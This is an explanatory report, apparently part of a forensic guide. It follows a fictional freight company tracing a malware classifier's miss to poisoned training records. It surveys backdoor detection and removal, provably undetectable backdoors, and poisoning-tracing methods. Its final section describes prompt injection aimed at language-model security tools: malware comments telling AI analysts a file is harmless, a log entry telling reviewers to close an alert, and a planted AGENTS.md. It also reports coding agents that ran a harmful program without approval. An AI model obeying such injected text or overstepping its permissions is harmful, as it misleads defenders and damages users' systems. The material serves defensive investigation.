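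The programme's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Models tested | Detector's method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | Statistics of the weights | 0.99 |
| PDF malware | Influence of each input feature | up to 0.99 |
| PDF malware | Gradients calculated on triggered inputs | 0.91 |
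| PDF malware | A network that reads the raw weights | 0.80 |
| PDF malware | Histograms of the weights | 0.67 |
| Android malware | Statistics of the weights | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic | Statistics of the weights | 0.72 |

The table of results for weight statistics only numbers the three malware rounds, so their identification here relies on their order by date.

Reese and colleagues report AUCs for these detectors, but not how many backdoored models they missed at a fixed rate of false alarms. Assuming that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width gives a rough estimate. If investigators accept false alarms on 5% of clean models, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 would catch about 95% of backdoored models, and one with an AUC of 0.72 would catch about 21%.

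The detector in the botnet round was also badly overconfident. Its cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers, was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model. The models' size may be part of the reason. Reese and colleagues found that weight statistics generally work less well on larger networks, where many small changes can add up to a backdoor.

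The good results might not carry over to a company's own classifier. In tests on image classifiers, detectors that did well in one round often did poorly on models from another. *TOP* (2021), an earlier paper, reports an AUC of about 0.75 for a detector tested on TrojAI's models after being calibrated on a different round. A high score also doesn't prove an attack, because models can pick up vulnerabilities from ordinary training data, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For example, one clean image classifier performed very differently on pictures of military facilities depending on whether they were taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. An attacker could exploit such a weakness without having planted it.

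### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some backdoors, there is a mathematical reason to expect every practical test to fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the verdict on any application by changing it slightly. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

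The paper gives two main constructions. In the first, the attacker adds a digital signature checker to an existing classifier. The classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Almost no input contains a valid signature by chance, so the classifier behaves normally until the attacker signs an input with the secret key. The checker then sets the output. Someone who examines the model's structure might notice the checker, but without the key they could not find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

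The second construction works even against a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a learning method called random Fourier features, which gives verdicts of the form:

verdict = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input. The training algorithm draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ from the data. The attacker instead draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden regularity in one secret direction. Adding the secret key to x then shifts all the cosines by about half a cycle, which reverses their signs and therefore the verdict.

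| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Who cannot detect it | A tester who can only submit inputs | A tester who also has the weights and training data |
| Which models | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by particular methods |
| What the attacker controls | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| What the proof assumes | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard to solve |

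A similar construction for networks with ReLU units, a common type of neuron, relies on a different hardness assumption. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but modern cryptography depends on the first, and encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the lattice problems being hard.

These theorems don't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. Someone who can only contribute files to the freight company's outside feed controls neither the finished model nor the random numbers. The person who signed in to the training server might have controlled both, and a vendor does. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer used them. A company that trains its own models can take its random numbers from a trusted source and record them, which would let investigators repeat the training and compare the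 results.

To trigger the random-feature backdoor, the attacker adds the same key to every input. Investigators who recovered a triggered input and its original could subtract the original from the triggered version to obtain the key.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that one common kind of poisoning can't produce this level of secrecy. In this kind, information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of its training records. For the backdoor to work, the attacker's training run must have learned the rule for recognising the trigger from those labelled examples. An investigator with the model and an equal number of labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too.

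To test this, Kaneko trained four language models to respond to a secret pattern in sequences of 16 numbers. When the pattern depended on one position, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the investigator's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a random combination of all the positions, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The proof does not cover clean-label poisoning, where the information about the trigger is in the inputs. It also assumes the investigator has enough labelled examples of the trigger, but there may be only one after a single missed attack.

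### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Investigators may be able to make a model safe without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

One example is a program P that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y more reliably, the user picks a random number u, asks P for x + u and y − u, and then asks P to add the two results. For 20 + 30 with u = 7, P would calculate 27 + 23. The u cancels out, so the answer is still 50, but P never receives the original question. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. Each repetition asks P different questions, so a fault that affects one particular question has little influence on the final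 answer.

For a classifier, the equivalent is to work out the correct label for a suspicious input from the model's answers to random inputs. This is possible only if the correct labels follow a simple enough mathematical rule. The 2024 paper proves results for labels close to a linear or polynomial function, and for another class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Its assumptions concern only the real data and labels, so the model's maker can have tampered with it in any way. However, there is no reason to expect the boundary between malicious and harmless software to be so simple. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

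A simpler approach is to add random noise to the input several times and average the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this neutralises a backdoor if the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can make larger changes, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

Ordinary retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can convert any neural network into one that gives the same outputs but does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. Training such a model further on clean data would leave the backdoor in place.

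Selective amnesia, one of the practical methods in the TrojAI report, retrains the model on randomly labelled clean data until it forgets both its main task and any backdoor. The model then relearns the main task from a small set of correctly labelled data. Reese and colleagues report that this outperformed earlier methods on images and text, but they conclude that defenders can't be certain any removal is complete. If a company has enough trusted data, training a new model from scratch is safer.

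### What a clean result is worth

The more often a test misses backdoors, the less a clean result should reassure investigators. Imagine 100 suspect models, 20 of which have backdoors, and a test that raises false alarms on 5% of clean models. Of the 80 clean models, 76 pass. If the test catches 95% of backdoors, as the best TrojAI detectors do under the rough conversion above, one backdoored model also passes. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of having a backdoor, down from 20%. If the test catches only 21%, as in the botnet round, 16 backdoored models pass and the chance is still 17%.

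A company can estimate the miss rate for its own classifier by planting backdoors on purpose. The freight company trains 20 copies of its model in an isolated environment, each with a different known trigger. It uses very little poison because small amounts can leave traces too weak for tests of finished models to detect, as *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out. Suppose the trigger search finds 14 of the 20 backdoors, and the company has set its limit to give false alarms on 5% of clean models. If the investigators had put the chance of a backdoor in the suspect model at 20%, a clean result would reduce it to about 7%.

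That estimate applies only to triggers like the ones the company planted. An attacker might have combined more features, and for backdoors like those Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, a clean result would mean almost nothing. The company should therefore record which triggers it tried, how large the changes were and how many planted backdoors the test found, not just that the model "passed".

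In the freight company's case, the search finds no feature outside the range of its clean models. Copying groups of the installer's feature values into other malicious files doesn't get them past the March model either. A hidden trigger looks less likely, but the 45 missed reference files are still unexplained. The investigators' best lead is the training records for that family.

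## Tracing a wrong verdict to training records and their source

To explain the March model's fault, the freight company's investigators can trace the missed installer to the training records that led the model to label it harmless, and then trace those records to whoever supplied them.

### What tracing needs

Tracing starts from a confirmed wrong verdict, meaning an exact input and the wrong label the model gave it. It also requires the model, its training data and its training procedure.

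An analyst should first confirm by hand that the verdict was wrong. If somebody reported a harmless program as missed malware, tracing would lead to genuine harmless records and their honest contributors. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) warn in *UTrace* that someone could make such a false report on purpose to incriminate a contributor.

Before tracing, investigators should compare the two training snapshots and list every record added, removed or relabelled. Tracing methods examine only records still in the training set. If someone had deleted the family's malicious examples, the model might have stopped recognising the family, and tracing would have missed the deletion. At the freight company, the comparison shows 40,000 records added, none removed and none relabelled, so the investigators can limit their search to the new records.

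They can't look these up by family, because the company records a family name only for files labelled malicious. Any of the family's files labelled "harmless" are mixed in with ordinary software.

### Searching for groups of records

One record's contribution to a verdict is hard to measure because poisoning usually works through many records together. *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) first tested influence functions, a standard way of estimating each record's effect. On a small image dataset, these identified poisoned records with precision and recall below 69%. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

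Their own method, which later papers call Poison Forensics, looks for groups instead:

1. For each record, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would move if training pushed the model towards having no opinion about that record, with equal probabilities for every label. This estimates how the record affected the model.
2. Split the records into two groups with similar movements.
3. Make the model "unlearn" one group by briefly training it to have no opinion about those records while keeping its answers on the rest. This approximates a model that never saw the group, without the cost of training one.
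4. Run the missed input through the altered model. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong verdict as before, the group is innocent, so drop it. Test the other group in the same way.
5. Split the remaining records again, and repeat until the method can neither split nor drop anything more.

The test in step 4 uses the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the wrong label:

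a group is innocent if loss before unlearning ≥ loss after unlearning

In one image test, the average loss on the wrong verdict was 0.09 before unlearning, which means the model gave that verdict a probability of about 91%. After the model unlearned an innocent group of training records, the loss fell to 0.02 (about 98%), so the model was slightly more confident in the wrong verdict. After it unlearned the poisoned group, the loss rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%).

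Shan and colleagues measured precision (the share of flagged records that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that the method found). They tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong verdicts for each. The lowest precision was 98.4% and the lowest recall was 96.8%.

| Test | Training records | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
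| Image backdoor with wrong labels (ImageNet) | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Clean-label image attack without a trigger (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Clean-label malware backdoor (EMBER) | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The malware test poisoned 1% of the training set, or 6,000 records, using an attack that Severi, Meyer and colleagues introduced in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020). At the reported rates, the method would miss about 108 of these records and wrongly flag about 48 clean ones. The missed records may contribute little to the attack. In an image test, Shan and colleagues removed the poisoned records their method had missed and repeated the attack. Its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned records at random.

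The method is designed for neural networks, which the freight company uses. With a decision-tree classifier such as LightGBM, investigators could group the training records by source and date, then retrain the classifier with one group left out at a time.

### Poisoning, evasion and ordinary error

The first round of Poison Forensics can also indicate whether training data caused the miss. If it did, the model can usually unlearn one of the two groups and still give the wrong verdict. If the miss was due to a disguised file or was an ordinary error, it depends on the exact position of the model's boundary, so unlearning either group changes the verdict. Shan and colleagues tested this on five datasets, using 100 examples of each of four evasion attacks and 100 ordinary errors per dataset. The method correctly ruled out poisoning in every case.

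These tests did not include models trained on records mislabelled by accident. Such records would probably look like poisoned ones, because the wrong verdict would depend on them in the same way.

### Attempts to mislead the search

An attacker who knows how the method works can try to confuse the grouping. Shan and colleagues tested four such attacks. They made poisoned records resemble clean ones, filled the gap between the two with extra records, split the poison into two dissimilar groups, and put two triggers in one input.

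The first two mostly damaged the attack itself. In a face-recognition test, 10,000 extra records reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21.0%, but tracing precision only from 99.8% to 94.1%. That 5.7-point drop is still larger than the worst loss given in the paper's overview, which is less than 4%. When Shan and colleagues tried to split the poison in the same test, the attack still succeeded about 97% of the time, and precision and recall stayed at 96.9% or higher. They did not try any of the four on the malware attack.

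Rose and colleagues later found a better way to mislead methods based on unlearning. They gave many of the poisoned images random labels, so that the model was only weakly confident in the wrong verdict. Unlearning makes a model less certain, so it had little effect on a model that was already uncertain. When one of ten contributors had supplied poisoned data, a method that unlearned each contributor's data in turn identified the culprit 22% of the time, compared with 99% for UTrace, which does not use unlearning.

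### Ranking contributors

UTrace ranks the people or organisations that supplied the training data. Rose and colleagues designed it for data owners who train a model together without sharing their records, but a company could apply the same scoring to accounts on a sample feed.

The method relies on gradients. An example's gradient shows how the model's weights would have to change to fit that example better. UTrace calculates the missed file's gradient as if the wrong label were correct, and compares it with each training record's gradient at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

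record's score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × cosine similarity of the two gradients)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The learning rate is the size of the training steps at that point. A high score means training on the record also pushed the model towards the wrong verdict.

A contributor's score is the average of its k highest record scores. Suppose a contributor supplies 50,000 records, of which 50 are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest average zero. With k = 32, the contributor's score is 0.9. Averaging over all its records would give 0.0009, which is too small to notice.

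The company has to save checkpoints during training to use UTrace, whereas Poison Forensics needs only the finished model and the training data. In the malware test, UTrace used 20 checkpoints and compressed each gradient to 64 numbers. Storing the compressed gradients for 600,000 records takes about 3 GB at four bytes per number.

Rose and colleagues split the EMBER data among ten owners and gave 6,000 poisoned records to between one and four of them. They set the threshold for accusing an owner so that about 0.1% of innocent owners would exceed it. The table shows the share of poisoned owners that each method identified. The backdoor by Severi and colleagues uses the features that matter most to the classifier, while the other backdoor uses random features.

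| Poisoned owners | Important features: UTrace | Important features: unlearning | Random features: UTrace | Random features: unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 32.8% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 98.4% | 5.2% | 0% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 0% |

With random features, UTrace usually scored the guilty owners too low for an accusation, but it still ranked them near the top, with a mean average precision of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect ranking). Investigators can therefore use the ranking to decide whose records to examine first.

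Unlearning did badly when four owners had poisoned data, partly because it tested the owners separately. Suppose accounts A and B each upload the same 100 poisoned records. If investigators retrain without A's data, B's copies still cause the fault, so A looks innocent. If they then restore A's data and remove B's, B looks innocent too. Rose and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting, where one model can fit the clean and the poisoned data equally well, even perfect retraining fails in this way. Investigators should therefore remove all the suspect records together, even if they came from different accounts.

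### False accusations on unbalanced data

In federated learning, organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains on its own records and sends only its changes to the model's weights to a central server. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, which traces a wrong verdict to the participants responsible. The server saves the model and every participant's changes, typically every ten training rounds. It then estimates how far each participant's changes pushed the model towards that verdict.

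This score alone would flag honest participants who hold many examples with that label. For instance, an organisation with mostly harmless files pushes the model towards labelling everything harmless. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, using a random input in place of the missed one.

| Participant | Push on the missed input | Push on a random input |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | Strong | Weak |
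| Honest, with many examples of the label | Strong | Strong |
| Honest, with few examples of the label | Weak | Weak |

The method groups participants with similar pairs of scores. Among the groups that pushed towards the wrong verdict, it flags as malicious those whose push on the random input was comparatively weak. Jia and colleagues tested it on four image datasets and one dataset of short texts, but not on malware. The tests usually had 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The method classified at least 95% of participants correctly in every main test and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest ones.

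FLForensics can also be applied to ordinary training on pooled data by treating each record as a participant. In a test on 20,431 images with very unequal numbers in each class, the attacker's chosen label was one of the common ones. Poison Forensics found all the poisoned records but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. An influence-based method wrongly flagged 19.1% of the clean records, and FLForensics 0.8%. With a tenth of the images poisoned, these rates mean that about 37% of the records flagged by Poison Forensics were poisoned, compared with about 93% for FLForensics.

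This is only one experiment on images, but it matters in security because harmless files usually far outnumber malicious ones, and attackers want their files classified as harmless. The malware test by Shan and colleagues avoided the problem because half of EMBER's labelled training files are malicious. A company that trains on files in the proportions it receives them should not expect 99% precision.

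When few records are poisoned, even a search with a low error rate can flag more harmless records than poisoned ones. In a training set with a million harmless records, wrongly flagging 18.9% would implicate 189,000 of them, and 0.8% would still implicate 8,000. Limiting the search to the freight company's 40,000 new records would reduce the number at 0.8% to about 320, but analysts would still have to examine the flagged records.

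### Tracing without gradients

Companies that train large models rarely keep gradients. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, which traces harmful suggestions from a code-writing model using only the suggestion, the prompt that produced it and the training files. A separate language model first describes the unsafe behaviour. The system then retrieves the training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each one behaves in the same unsafe way. The standard tests usually had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy against ten attacks, including two designed to evade the system. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) extend tracing to the documents that language models search.

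Investigators of a malware classifier can also look for training records that resemble the missed file. This should work if the poison consists of mislabelled malware from the same family. It may fail for clean-label backdoors, because the poisoned records share only the trigger with the malware. Comparing a few features at a time might help, much as CodeTracer compares small pieces of code rather than whole files.

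CodeTracer treats every file with the same unsafe behaviour as poisoned, but honest programmers also write insecure code. A match therefore shows that a record could have caused the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the record.

### Removing the records and retraining

The freight company's investigators run Poison Forensics on the 40,000 new records. In the first round, the wrong verdict remains when the model unlearns one group of records but disappears when it unlearns the other, which points to the training data. The search ends with 212 suspect records. Analysts examine them by hand and find that 32 really are harmless. The other 180 belong to the installer's family but are all labelled "harmless".

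The investigators next test whether these 180 records caused the fault by removing them and retraining the model. Ordinary retraining also flips some verdicts, so they need controls. They train on four versions of the March data, using the same code and settings, with five sets of random starting weights for each version.

| Training data | Reference files caught, out of 60 | Installer's score |
|---|---|---|
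| Full March set | 13 to 17 | 0.27 to 0.35 |
| Without 180 random harmless records | 13 to 18 | 0.27 to 0.36 |
| Without the 180 traced records | 59 to 60 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| With the 180 traced records relabelled as malicious | 60 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

Retraining on the full set reproduces the fault in March's model, which missed 45 of the 60 files. Removing random records does not fix it, so neither retraining nor a slightly smaller dataset explains the recovery. Correcting the labels also fixes the fault, so the labels caused it rather than something hidden in the files. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are already correct, so only removing the records could have helped.

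This is strong evidence that the 180 records caused the miss, but it is not evidence of intent, because honest mislabelling would have given the same results.

If detection had recovered only partly, the investigators might have missed some of the poisoned records. In one of the image tests by Jia and colleagues, FLForensics missed a tenth of the malicious participants. After the researchers removed the participants it had identified and retrained the model, the attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%. The company should also run the whole reference set through the repaired model before deploying it, in case the removal has caused new errors elsewhere.

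### From records to accounts

The investigators trace the 180 records to their source by joining each record's hash to the account that uploaded it, the history of its label, and the storage log that shows who wrote to the training data. All 180 arrived through the purchased feed, which lets contributors label their own uploads. One account supplied 171 of them between 9 and 13 February. That account had opened on 30 January, five weeks before the March model went live. The other nine came from four older accounts.

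The investigators also retrain without the 171 records but with the other nine, and detection recovers, so the nine were not enough to cause the fault on their own. They may be ordinary labelling mistakes, or the same person may have used several accounts. The feed supplier can check whether the accounts share sign-in addresses, payment details or upload software.

An account name does not identify the person using it. Jia and colleagues note that malicious participants in federated learning may be fakes or genuine participants whose systems an attacker has taken over, and the same is true of feed accounts. If an account's behaviour changes suddenly after years of ordinary uploads, someone may have stolen it. A five-week-old account has no such history, so it could belong to an attacker or an inexperienced new contributor.

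Without lineage, searching for copies of suspect content may not reveal its source. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, an online feed that generates deliberately faulty text and code for each request to corrupt AI training data. In 2,000 collected documents, each fault confirmed by hand appeared exactly once, so searching the web for a particular fault could lead only to the feed. The researchers instead relied on records of what web crawlers had collected. An attacker could likewise make every malware sample slightly different. Searching by file hash would then fail, but a record of who uploaded each file would still work.

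### Three routes into the training data

Each route into the training data leaves different evidence and needs a different repair.

| Route | Typical evidence | Possible innocent cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public submission | Normal uploads through the feed, and the same files in other customers' deliveries | A contributor's labelling mistake | Hold back new accounts' files and check their labels independently |
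| Stolen account or break-in | Changes from an unfamiliar address, or records with no matching delivery | Travel, an emergency repair or a data migration | Close the way in, replace the passwords and restore the data from a trusted copy |
| Insider | Changes from the person's usual computer, within their permissions, with no work request | Routine relabelling that nobody documented | Require a second person to approve bulk changes |

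Severi and colleagues studied clean-label backdoors planted through public submissions. The attacker uploads harmless programs containing the trigger to a platform where security companies buy samples. Antivirus products label the samples, so the altered programs must still scan as harmless. Severi and colleagues scanned their altered programs with two commercial antivirus products, and none of the labels changed.

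Severi and colleagues poisoned 1% of EMBER's training data with a trigger made of eight features. LightGBM then caught less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger, down from all of it before the attack. In this test, the attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. They also built a tool that alters real Windows programs, but it could control only 17 features. With those, the same strategy reduced detection to 56%.

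Filtering the training data stopped that attack but not a stealthier one. An anomaly detector removed all 6,000 poisoned records, along with 11,480 harmless ones, and detection rose to 99%. The stealthier attack used combinations of values common in harmless software, and the same filter removed only 204 of its 6,000 records. This attack was weaker, however, since the model still caught 83% of the malware with the trigger.

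Commercial classifiers may train on tens or hundreds of millions of files, according to Severi and colleagues, so poisoning 1% of the data could take a million uploads or more. An attack on that scale should leave plenty of evidence in the platform's records, even if the attacker spreads it over many accounts. The freight company's feed is an easier target because its contributors set their own labels.

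An attacker who breaks in can skip the feed and write to the training data directly. The freight company must consider this because someone signed in to its training server in late February. The storage log shows that the session read several folders but changed nothing. An intruder with an administrator's password might have edited that log, so the investigators ask the feed supplier for its own list of February deliveries. The list contains all 180 hashes, labelled "harmless". The intruder therefore did not add those records or change their labels on the company's server, although the same person could still have opened the feed account.

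An insider is the hardest to recognise, because changing labels may be part of the job. A stolen account can look much the same, especially if the intruder works through the owner's computer. Investigators can check whether the owner was at work when the labels were changed, and ask other analysts to label the same files without seeing the earlier labels. If the suspect's labels differ from theirs only for one malware family, general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. At the freight company, the supplier's list makes an insider at the company unlikely, unless that person also controlled the feed account.

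The evidence now points to public submission, but the contributor may have made a mistake. For example, a new contributor's upload script might label every file harmless by default. The investigators should ask the supplier for everything else the account uploaded, because a faulty script would probably have mislabelled other malware families too.

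## Security tools built on language models

The freight company's classifier turns each file into a fixed list of numbers, so it can't follow instructions hidden in a file. Security tools built on language models lack this protection because they read logs, suspicious files and threat reports as text. Some also fetch stored documents, keep notes between sessions, or act on their conclusions by closing alerts and running commands.

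An attacker can steer such a tool by putting instructions in text that it will read, a technique called prompt injection. It works because the model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is analysing as one stretch of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. The attacker doesn't need to change the model's weights, so their hash and signature will still be correct afterwards.

Suppose the freight company also has a language-model assistant that reads alerts and decides which ones an analyst should see. On 10 March, a monitoring system raised an alert that 31 sensors had stopped reporting, and the assistant closed it as planned maintenance, although the IT department had planned none. A log entry attached to the alert contains text describing the outage as approved and an instruction for automated reviewers to close the alert.

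### Four places to look for interference

The text that reaches the model can include the owner's instructions, the item under analysis, retrieved documents and saved notes. For every verdict, investigators need a full copy of this text, marked to show where each part came from. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's ranking, only accelerator memory disappears faster than this text. If the freight company had kept only the alert and the decision, it couldn't have told which part of the text had misled the assistant.

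| Where the corruption is | Records that reveal it | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The input being analysed | The complete text sent to the model, and the original file or log | Remove the suspect passage and keep everything else the same |
| The retrieval store | Which documents the tool fetched for each verdict, and who added or edited them | Repeat with a copy of the store from before the suspect documents arrived |
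| The memory | Dated copies of saved notes and instruction files, and what wrote each one | Repeat in a new session with empty memory, then restore the notes a few at a time |
| The model's own training | The model's version and hash, and the lineage of its training data | Send the same complete text to a version trained without the suspect data |

Investigators should also compare the owner's instructions with the last approved copy, because a careless edit could have the same effect as an attack.

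If a model has a backdoor, removing the passage that contains its trigger can correct the verdict even though the fault is in the model's training. To separate a backdoor from prompt injection, investigators can send the same text to unrelated models. An injected instruction may work on many of them, whereas a trigger should have no effect on a model that never learned it. This test isn't conclusive, because some models resist injected instructions better than others.

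### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Malware authors have been trying prompt injection since at least 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes Skynet, an apparently unfinished program containing an instruction for AI models to report that it was not malware. Check Point tested the instruction on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and it failed with both. Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026), a Cisco Talos study, traces the technique to another program, FRUITSHELL, which opens with a comment telling AI tools that it only generates prime numbers.

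Fetterman examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques shifted the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

Groups linked to governments use such messages too. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, from September 2026, describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script asked for help with building a nuclear weapon, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to read further. *macOS.Gaslight* analyses Mac spyware that SentinelLABS links to North Korea with high confidence. The spyware contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and full disks, which are intended to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether they work.

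Both programs were designed to stop the analysis rather than to get a false "harmless" verdict. A company should therefore log refusals and unfinished analyses as well as verdicts. Investigators should also check what the pipeline does with a file after a refusal. If the pipeline lets the file through, the refusal has the same effect as a missed detection.

These messages are easy to search for because, as Fetterman points out, they have to be in plain text for a language model to read them. Older detection methods, such as pattern matching and behavioural rules, also still work, according to an analysis of similar spyware that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*. However, the static scanners on VirusTotal were still missing the Mac spyware when SentinelLABS wrote about it.

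A comment addressed to AI tools does nothing when the program runs, so it is good evidence that somebody meant to mislead them. Only a test on the tool in question can show whether the attempt succeeded. The comment does not identify its author either, since Fetterman found FRUITSHELL's comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different actors.

### Poisoned documents in an intrusion detector

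Some tools fetch relevant documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (August 2026), Apurba, Hasan and colleagues measured how far a corrupted document store can mislead an intrusion detector that uses this method.

The detector describes a network flow in words and retrieves the five most similar records from 2,000 labelled examples. It then prompts Mistral-7B, a small language model, to label the flow as benign or as one of nine types of attack. The test used 499 flows, about 50 from each of the ten classes, and was repeated with three random seeds. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the ten classes. Each F1 score combines two measures: of the flows given a label, the share that belong to that class, and of the flows in the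 class, the share that the detector labels correctly. A perfect detector scores 1.

Apurba and colleagues poisoned the store by adding attack records falsely labelled as benign. Their defence moves suspicious records down the ranking before the model reads them. Its most important check compares each record with the average record of every class, and penalises a record labelled benign if it looks more like an attack.

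| Poisoned records added, as a share of the store | Macro-F1 without the defence | Macro-F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The abstract gives the defence's "recovery" as 1.0 at 1% poisoning and 0.57 at 30%. Recovery here is the defended detector's score under attack divided by the undefended detector's score before the attack. By the same calculation, the undefended detector kept 0.62 of its score at 30% poisoning, so the defence slightly lowered the score. It made almost no difference at 5%, and at 1% its advantage was about the same as with no poisoning. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that the defended detector can score lower than the undefended one, and explain that moving records down the ranking can also displace useful ones.

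The detector was weak even before it was poisoned. XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, scored 0.678 on the same flows. In a separate test on 200 flows, the five fetched records included at least one of the correct class only 19% of the time, compared with about 41% for five records picked at random from a store with equal numbers of each class. An investigator who found a wrong verdict from this detector should therefore first suspect an ordinary error. The experiment also can't show how much the same poison would damage a more accurate tool.

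Apurba and colleagues also added instructions to one of the retrieved records. When the model had five records, the instructions changed between 0.6% and 2.4% of verdicts, depending on the wording. When it had only the altered record, they changed between 35% and 55%. Investigators therefore need to know how many documents the tool fetched, as well as which ones. The defence couldn't help with a single record because there was nothing to reorder. With five records, it lowered the score for three of the five wordings, in one case from 0.240 to 0.161.

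Comparing records with class averages may be more useful for finding poison than for neutralising it. Investigators could list every record whose label disagrees with the class it most resembles, then look up who added it. They would need averages from a trusted copy of the store; Apurba and colleagues calculated theirs before adding any poison. Poisoned records written to resemble benign traffic might still pass the check. As with duplicate training records, investigators should remove all the suspect records together when they repeat the classification.

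### Saved notes and instruction files

Corrupted memory is harder to notice because the session that goes wrong may contain nothing suspicious. An attacker could have corrupted the memory weeks earlier, through a document that the tool summarised and saved.

Coding agents, which write and run programs, also load certain instruction files automatically, and a planted file can work much like a false memory. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a case that the company Forever Security reported in October. The company had found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions for an AI coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran, but couldn't determine how the file got there.

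A record of which program created the file might have answered that question. If a web browser created it, the customer probably downloaded it, perhaps unknowingly. If a remote session created it, an intruder was already on the machine, and the planted file was a later step in an ordinary break-in. For the same reason, each note an assistant saves should include the date, the session and the source it came from.

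### Machine traces that look like an ordinary break-in

When a manipulated tool can run commands, the damage may look just like an intruder's work. The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) introduces Friendly Fire, a demonstration the institute published on 8 July. Its researchers added misleading text and a harmful program to a software library, then asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to test the library for security problems. Both agents ran the program without asking the user for approval.

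The AI Now Institute developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it then worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers report repeating it "numerous times, with success" but don't give a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

In some runs, the model noted that files did not belong to the original library but ran the program anyway. Such a remark would be valuable to an investigator if the company had kept the agent's session record. Questioning the model about the files is less reliable. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained injected instructions, neither found any.

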